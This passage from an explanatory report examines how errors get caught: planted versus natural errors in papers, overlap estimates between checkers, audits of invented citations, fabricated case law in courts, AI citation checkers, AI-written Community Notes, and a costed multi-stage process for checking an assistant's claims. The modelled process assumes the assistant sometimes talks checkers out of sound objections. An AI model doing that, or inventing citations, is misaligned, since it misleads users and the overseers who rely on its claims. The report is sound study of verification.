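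Comparing these scores with o3's 21.1% would be misleading, because that figure includes the duplicated images. o3 found 34.6% of the 48 SPOT errors that did not depend on figures. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, although a person checked each grade. By 2026 the retraction notices had been public for at least a year, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Google's tool can also search the web. Zhang and Abernethy did not allow web searches because a model might find the authors' explanation there.

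Natural errors can be easier to find than planted ones. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 2.4% of the mathematical errors planted in astrophysics papers when asked for a referee report, and 45.2% when given long instructions. Both figures are below the 55.2% it found of real errors. The papers, instructions and grading all differed, but an error that invalidates a theorem may also be easier to notice than a changed sign in a minor term. The detection rate for planted errors could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for natural ones.

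Tests on admitted errors have their own bias because they leave out errors that everyone has overlooked, which matter most for estimating what remains. They are also unfair to human referees, because they include serious errors that referees missed or failed to stop but not the ones they caught before publication. An AI reviewer that finds half of the errors in such a test would be a useful addition to peer review, but the result would not show that it is better than a human referee.

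### What the overlap between two checkers reveals

The second method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some deer, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. Inspectors can estimate the total number of errors in the same way, by treating each checker's list of errors as a batch.

Suppose one checker finds 30 errors, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second checker found 20 of the first checker's 30, which suggests that the second checker finds two thirds of all errors. If the second checker's 40 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 60. Together the checkers found 50 different errors (30 + 40 − 20), so about ten remain.

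Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gave the general rule. If the checkers find *A* and *B* errors, with *C* in common, then:

estimated total = *AB* / *C*

estimated number still unfound = (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*) / *C*

This method is appealing because it uses the natural errors in the paper, and nobody has to know the right answers in advance. But it relies on an assumption Polya called essential, that the two checkers' chances of noticing an error are independent. If they tend to find the same errors, *C* is larger and the estimate is too low.

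The table shows how serious this is for a paper with 100 errors and two checkers who each find 70. The correlation is between the checkers' misses, as defined earlier.

| Correlation | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 91 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 53.2 | 86.8 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 57.4 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| 0.6 | 61.6 | 78.4 | 1.1 | 21.6 |

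As the correlation between checkers rises, more errors remain, but the estimate of how many remain falls. Two checkers with the same blind spots will produce very similar lists of errors, and an editor could easily take their agreement as a sign that few are left to find.

Litvak's results can be used to check the rule because the total number of planted errors, 100, was known. The general-purpose models found 91, and adding both commercial reviewers raised this only to 93, so the models must also have found at least 55 of the 57 errors that one of those reviewers, Refine.ink, found. If the models count as one checker and Refine.ink as the other, the rule gives a total of at most 94 errors, with about one still unfound, but between seven and nine were actually unfound.

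Running the same model twice is even worse. Litvak's repeat runs found no new errors, so the rule would give an estimate of zero remaining errors, although even the best model had missed 29.

The problem is milder with human inspectors. Briand and colleagues tested the method on NASA software professionals' inspections of requirements documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors, and no version of the method was accurate enough for groups that small. For larger groups, they recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults.

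Ignoring differences in how hard errors are to find can make the estimate of remaining errors far too low. If four proofreaders in turn each had a 90% chance of catching any misprint, one in 10,000 would survive. But if some misprints are harder to see than others and 90% is the average, the true number could be 22 times as high, according to a calculation in *hazards of optimal proofreading*.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose six of the first checker's 30 errors were false alarms that the second checker did not repeat. Removing them lowers the estimated total from 60 to 48 and the estimated number still unfound from ten to four. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in the code of the Riemann hypothesis proof. They estimated how often one file uses something defined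 in another and compared the estimate with a complete list of true uses. A text search with a precision of 81.8% led to an estimate 1.22 times the true number, as expected (1/0.818). Someone should therefore confirm each objection before counting it.

A simpler option is to ask checkers how much they think they missed. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich put this question to 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom, and the median error in the resulting estimates was zero (*The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, 1999). Individual engineers could still have been far off in either direction. The AI models that Son and colleagues tested in 2025 judged themselves poorly, since their stated confidence was only weakly related to how many errors they found.

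### Audits of cited works

References suit an audit because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mainly social science) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). They searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked up those titles on Google Scholar.

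Some real works still could not be found, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. It rose fastest from mid-2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. If the trend held for the rest of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

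Most of the affected papers contained only a few such references, so rejecting the obviously bad papers would not remove most of the references. The excess was also larger in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing, which supports the explanation that language models caused it.

Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound. This is plausible because they accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors had copied could pass as real. But their subtraction assumes that the rate of ordinary failures stayed constant. If authors have started to cite more works that the databases don't cover, some of the rise isn't due to fabrication.

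Without such a baseline, a smaller audit produced a figure that was later withdrawn. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with others in the paper, İlter re-examined the work and withdrew the figure in the November version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter 2026).

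The original program read the references from PDF files, where the spaces between words often disappear. It looked for DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, but often included the text that followed. The combined string matched no publication, so the program recorded the DOI as invented. It also treated fragments of tables and captions as citations, and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

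For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files, checked them against several databases and reviewed 326 doubtful cases by hand with Claude's help. Of the 9,012 references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. The first audit had reported a rate more than 100 times too high, and none of the 939 citations it had called phantoms was among the 13.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two of them carried the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted, so a program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have accepted them. An automatic comparison of authors' names exposed only two of the nine.

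The 0.14% estimate is less certain than its published range of 0.08–0.25% suggests. That range treats the references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so a different sample of 50 papers could easily have given a different rate. No second person checked the verdicts, either. Still, the result is much closer to the rate Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv than to 17%. Misread PDFs also affect their method less, because the subtraction removes such mistakes if they are as common after 2022 as before.

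Both audits check only whether a cited work exists. They don't measure how often a real work fails to support the sentence that cites it, a problem Zhao and colleagues believe is more common and harder to detect.

### The missing comparison of human and AI reviewers

Each method could help settle whether human or AI reviewers miss more errors, but each depends on evidence that researchers have not yet produced. For planted errors, they would have to show that a reviewer's score predicts how many natural errors the same reviewer finds in similar papers. For the overlap method, they would have to show that the misses of human and AI reviewers are nearly uncorrelated. For an audit of references, they would have to compare how many bad references get past each kind of reviewer. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3%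 of those references were still there, but they did not give the same preprints to an AI reviewer.

Nguyen and colleagues made the closest existing comparison, using human and AI reviews of the same 70 conference papers. Of the paragraphs that either human or AI reviewers criticised, only about 23% were criticised by both. This could mean that people and AI systems find different errors, in which case using both would catch more than using either alone. It could also mean that many of one side's criticisms were wrong or unimportant. The papers had no list of known errors, so we can't tell from this study which explanation is right.

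The field still lacks a test in which specialists and current AI reviewers read the same papers with the same known errors. Recording who found each error would give each group's miss rate and the correlation between their misses, and including unaltered copies would reveal false alarms. Some of the papers should contain natural errors that their authors later admitted, and the referees should not have seen the papers before. Zubeldia and colleagues have already made 90 altered copies of 30 papers. If one specialist spent a day on each copy, the human reviews would take 90 days of specialist time.

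## Checking the factual answers of AI assistants

An editor and several referees usually read a paper before publication, but an AI assistant's answer goes straight to the person who asked. Some institutions do check these answers, or text copied from them. Journalists rate assistants' answers about the news, and lawyers and judges look for invented citations in court filings. Volunteers on the social network X add corrections to misleading posts, and AI increasingly drafts these corrections.

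### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest international tests of this kind. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The broadcasters' journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

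AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant faults in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

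These are shares of answers, and an answer contains many claims. If each answer made ten claims and each claim had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, 20% of answers would contain at least one error. The assistants could therefore have gotten most of their individual claims right. The raters also had an interest in the outcome, because assistants use broadcasters' journalism and compete with them for audiences, but journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents a story from their own newsroom.

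The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study, although companies have since replaced the models behind the assistants. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes newer audits which found that chatbots could get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. Someone who checked such an answer sentence by sentence might find nothing wrong.

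### Opponents and judges in court

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that an AI invented, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. He normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material. Charlotin had counted 1,398 decisions by early May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a slightly later count of 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026.

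Vaquill counted 1,492 decisions from the United States. People representing themselves were responsible for 885, and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many fake citations went unnoticed. According to *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, such counts are incomplete because a court may deal with the problem before the hearing, leave it out of the final decision or never publish the decision. Macintosh Zheng's *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (2026) found at least 211 fake cases in 111 Canadian decisions, but 54 of those decisions did not identify the fake citations. Part of the increase may also come from judges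 looking harder for fake citations.

Opposing lawyers and judges both find fakes in court filings, but the available studies don't count each group's finds separately. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, reviewed 114 American cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the errors, but didn't break the cases down by who found them. In a trademark case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel alerted the court to 13 fake citations and to invented quotations attributed to eight real cases.

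Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for fake cases, since an argument that rests on one will usually fail. Courts have recently added a financial reason. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025). The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*.

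Even people with a strong reason to check citations can miss fake ones. ABA Journal describes a dog custody dispute in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases, and the trial court adopted it. The opposing lawyer's client later appealed because the court had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but refused to help, because the client's own lawyer had submitted the order.

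Checking also takes time. In an Oregon case described by Development Corporate, opposing counsel spent at least 12 hours researching 15 fabricated citations, or about 48 minutes each. Establishing that something doesn't exist is slow. The errors are also getting harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

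### Software that checks legal citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI could take over some of this work. They planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and added AI-written case summaries, many of which were wrong. The AI systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

| System | Detection rate | Precision |
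|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a purpose-built harness | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same harness as GPT-5 | 66.9% | 16.9% |

GPT-5 found 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Gaps in the CourtListener database also caused false alarms. It had no record of 132 of the correct citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran out of steps before checking more than a third of the errors it missed in the categories the researchers examined.

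Precision would probably be lower on real filings, because they are likely to contain a smaller share of wrong citations than the dataset, where about a quarter were wrong. The researchers also had eight generations of ChatGPT's free model draft legal documents and checked over 8,000 of the resulting citations. Of the citations from the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, 1.23% were invented or matched a different case, compared with 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. If 6.57% of citations were wrong and Claude Code's detection and false positive rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 76% to roughly 41%.

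### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the correction system on X, volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, with no judge. Software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings, and X shows it widely only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Requiring this agreement makes it hard for one political side to push a note through, but a correct note can fail because its subject is divisive.

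In September 2025 X began to let AI systems write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed that both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, reports that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. On 30% of the posts with a shown note, only people had proposed notes.

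The best available figure for accuracy comes from a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues cite. Allen's team found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The study covered only that subject and predates the AI writers. The 97% figure also resembles a measure of precision, so it doesn't show how many misleading posts never got a note.

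AI writers could make notes less accurate without lowering the share that people rate as helpful. SpaceXAI trained its writer on what raters had found helpful, and uses other models to discard drafts that raters would probably reject. But some of the writer's safeguards examine evidence. For posts with images or video, for example, one model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources.

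Notes usually take hours to appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field test, found that successful human notes took a median of 5.9 hours to reach the status needed for display, and successful notes by the researchers' AI writer took 7.4 hours. X showed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes, but raters actively rejected fewer of the AI notes (1.1% compared with 4.1%). The AI writer started later, so its notes collected fewer ratings. By June 2026 the company's writer was faster, proposing the first note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one.

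These checks all depend on conditions missing from a private conversation with an assistant, where no opposing lawyer is paid to find the error and no crowd sees the answer. Anyone who wants such answers checked has to provide an opponent to challenge them.

### A proposed process for an assistant's claims

The process below is a proposal based on the evidence about all these forms of checking. Its parts have been tried separately, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

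1. A program splits the answer into single claims and keeps the question and the full answer with each one. It also lists claims that the answer implies without stating them, because a series of true sentences can still mislead.
2. The program sorts the claims by what would settle them: a database search, a calculation, a passage in a source, or knowledge of the subject.
3. Ordinary software looks up cited works, searches them for quoted words and redoes calculations. A failed search counts as an objection, not a verdict, because databases have gaps.
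4. Two models from different families, neither of them the assistant's, examine the remaining claims separately. They must open any sources. They do not see the assistant's name or its expressions of confidence.
5. The assistant answers each objection by correcting the claim, withdrawing it or supplying evidence. A checker can drop an objection only if it cites that evidence, and the record keeps both sides.
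6. An expert decides the claims that are still in dispute.
7. The organisers plant errors among the claims to measure the detection rate, and have experts re-examine a random sample of claims that passed.

Deleting a bad citation should not be enough for an assistant to satisfy the fifth step. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, according to Vaquill, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted an error faced serious consequences much less often. Developers could likewise reward an assistant for conceding sound objections, provided they also penalise it for giving up correct claims.

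### The process applied to 10,000 claims

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 claims, of which 600 (6%) are wrong. That is close to GPT-5.1's rate for legal citations, though rates in other subjects may be very different. Assume also that:

- Software can check 4,000 of the claims, including 300 wrong ones. It detects 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct claims.
- The two AI checkers examine the other 6,000 claims, including the other 300 wrong ones. Each misses 30% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims. An objection from either is enough.
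- The assistant concedes 60% of sound objections but persuades the checkers to drop 5% of them. It refutes 60% of unsound objections and never concedes one.
- The expert wrongly approves 10% of the false claims in dispute and approves all the correct ones.
- A software check costs one cent, an AI check or reply costs ten cents, and an expert decision costs $30, for 20 minutes at $90 an hour.

The 30% miss rate is similar to that of the best AI reviewers in tests with planted errors. The rates for replies are guesses. As for the expert's time, the scientists who rated criticisms of *Nature* papers needed about ten minutes per criticism, while the Oregon lawyers needed 48 minutes per fake citation.

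The first run in the table treats the AI checkers as independent. The second assumes a correlation of 0.4 between their misses and the same correlation between their false positives, slightly below the 0.44 that Kohli measured between the errors of nine AI judges.

| | Independent checkers | Correlated checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the software misses | 15 | 15 |
| Errors that both AI checkers miss | 27 | 52 |
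| Errors that survive because of a persuasive reply | 28 | 27 |
| Errors that the expert approves | 20 | 19 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 90 | 113 |
| Correct claims flagged | 630 | 521 |
| Claims sent to the expert | 447 | 394 |
| Total cost | $14,800 | $13,200 |

The share of accepted claims that are wrong falls from 6% to 0.9% with independent checkers and to 1.2% with correlated ones. The correlated checkers let through 23 more errors, but they would look better to someone who sees only the flags and the bills, because they raise fewer false alarms, send less work to the expert and cost less.

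When the checkers are independent, no single stage causes most of the surviving errors, but when they are correlated, 52 of the 113 surviving errors are ones that the AI checkers all miss. A perfect expert would remove only 19 more, because the expert never sees those 52. Money for better checking should therefore go first to the AI stage, for example to checkers that perform a different task.

The result could also be much worse if the checkers share the assistant's false beliefs. Checkers that each miss 30% of planted errors might then miss 50% of the assistant's own errors. With the same correlation, 35% of the errors would get past both checkers, or 105 errors instead of 52.

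The organisers would struggle to tell the two runs apart with a random audit. An expert checking 400 accepted claims, at a cost of $12,000, would expect to find about four errors in the first run and five in the second. Planting errors would show the difference more cheaply. If the organisers planted 200 among the claims for the AI checkers, independent checkers would jointly miss about 18 and correlated ones about 35. The AI checks would cost $40, and nobody would have to work out the right answers. The organisers would still need the audit to look for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

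### Delay and cost

People often act on an assistant's answer within minutes. The software could finish its checks in seconds and the models in minutes, but an expert might take days. Community Notes has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because a note can reduce further sharing of a post but can't undo earlier sharing. The full process therefore suits answers that can wait, such as those for a court filing or a medical guideline. It would also suit questions that many people ask, because one checked answer could serve them all until the facts change.

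With independent checkers, the process costs about $1.48 per claim, and the expert accounts for 91% of that. A legal brief with 30 citations would cost about $44 to check. Vaquill found that when American courts ordered lawyers in these cases to pay, the median amount was $3,000. But checking a five-claim answer to a casual question would cost $7.40, which is far too much.

A cheaper version would leave out the expert and remove every claim still in dispute. This would cost about 14 cents per claim and, with independent checkers, leave 70 errors instead of 90. It would also remove 252 correct claims, or 2.7% of all the correct ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for everyday questions, but it would not be if the removed claims included a warning that a patient needed. Marking disputed claims rather than removing them would avoid this loss, but readers may then rely on the marks instead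 of checking the claims themselves.

### Who pays and who appoints the checker

At present, much of the work of checking falls to people who did not write the false claim. Opposing lawyers and judges spend hours looking for cases that don't exist. Macintosh Zheng, who is building a tool for verifying citations, points out that requiring people to certify their citations doesn't help when they don't know that AI invents cases. People representing themselves submitted the fake cases in 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions, and they are also the least able to pay for checks. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query.

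The company that provides the assistant is a better candidate to pay, because it earns money from the answers and can spread the cost of checking over many users. Public money would be best spent on open databases, which would improve every citation checker. Canada already has a free one, CanLII, but it did not allow access by AI agents when Liu, Stammbach and Henderson wrote *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. They also suggest that courts automatically check the citations in filings on arrival, as some courts already do for other defects.

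A company that pays for checking should not also choose the checker, because it could pick one that rarely objects. It could instead pay into a fund. An outside body could then assign the checkers, as the ERROR programme does, and publish their scores for finding planted errors. But outsiders can have interests of their own, as the broadcasters do, so they too should have to publish their criteria and verdicts.

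Community Notes offers a partial solution. SpaceXAI has a conflict of interest because it runs the system and operates its largest AI writer, but volunteers decide which notes appear, and the scoring software and its data are public, so anyone can recalculate the result. An outside body could check assistants' claims in a similar way if users agreed to release their conversations, or if it used its own test questions.

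### Claims on which experts disagree

Some disputed claims have no settled answer. Scientists disagreed about 14% of criticisms of *Nature* papers. If experts disagreed at the same rate about the 447 claims in the first run, about 63 would have no clear verdict. Using a single expert would hide this disagreement, because that expert would decide every claim.

Two experts should separately judge whether each important claim is correct. If they disagree, the assistant should describe the disagreement and the evidence on each side, and the organisers should count the claim as neither an error nor a pass. This would complicate the error count but make it more accurate.

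It would also let a company defend a false claim by finding one expert willing to support it. The outside body should therefore choose the experts and require each to say what evidence would change their verdict. If that evidence already exists, the assistant can look it up. If it doesn't, and the claim matters enough, the two experts can use their answers as the starting point for an adversarial collaboration.
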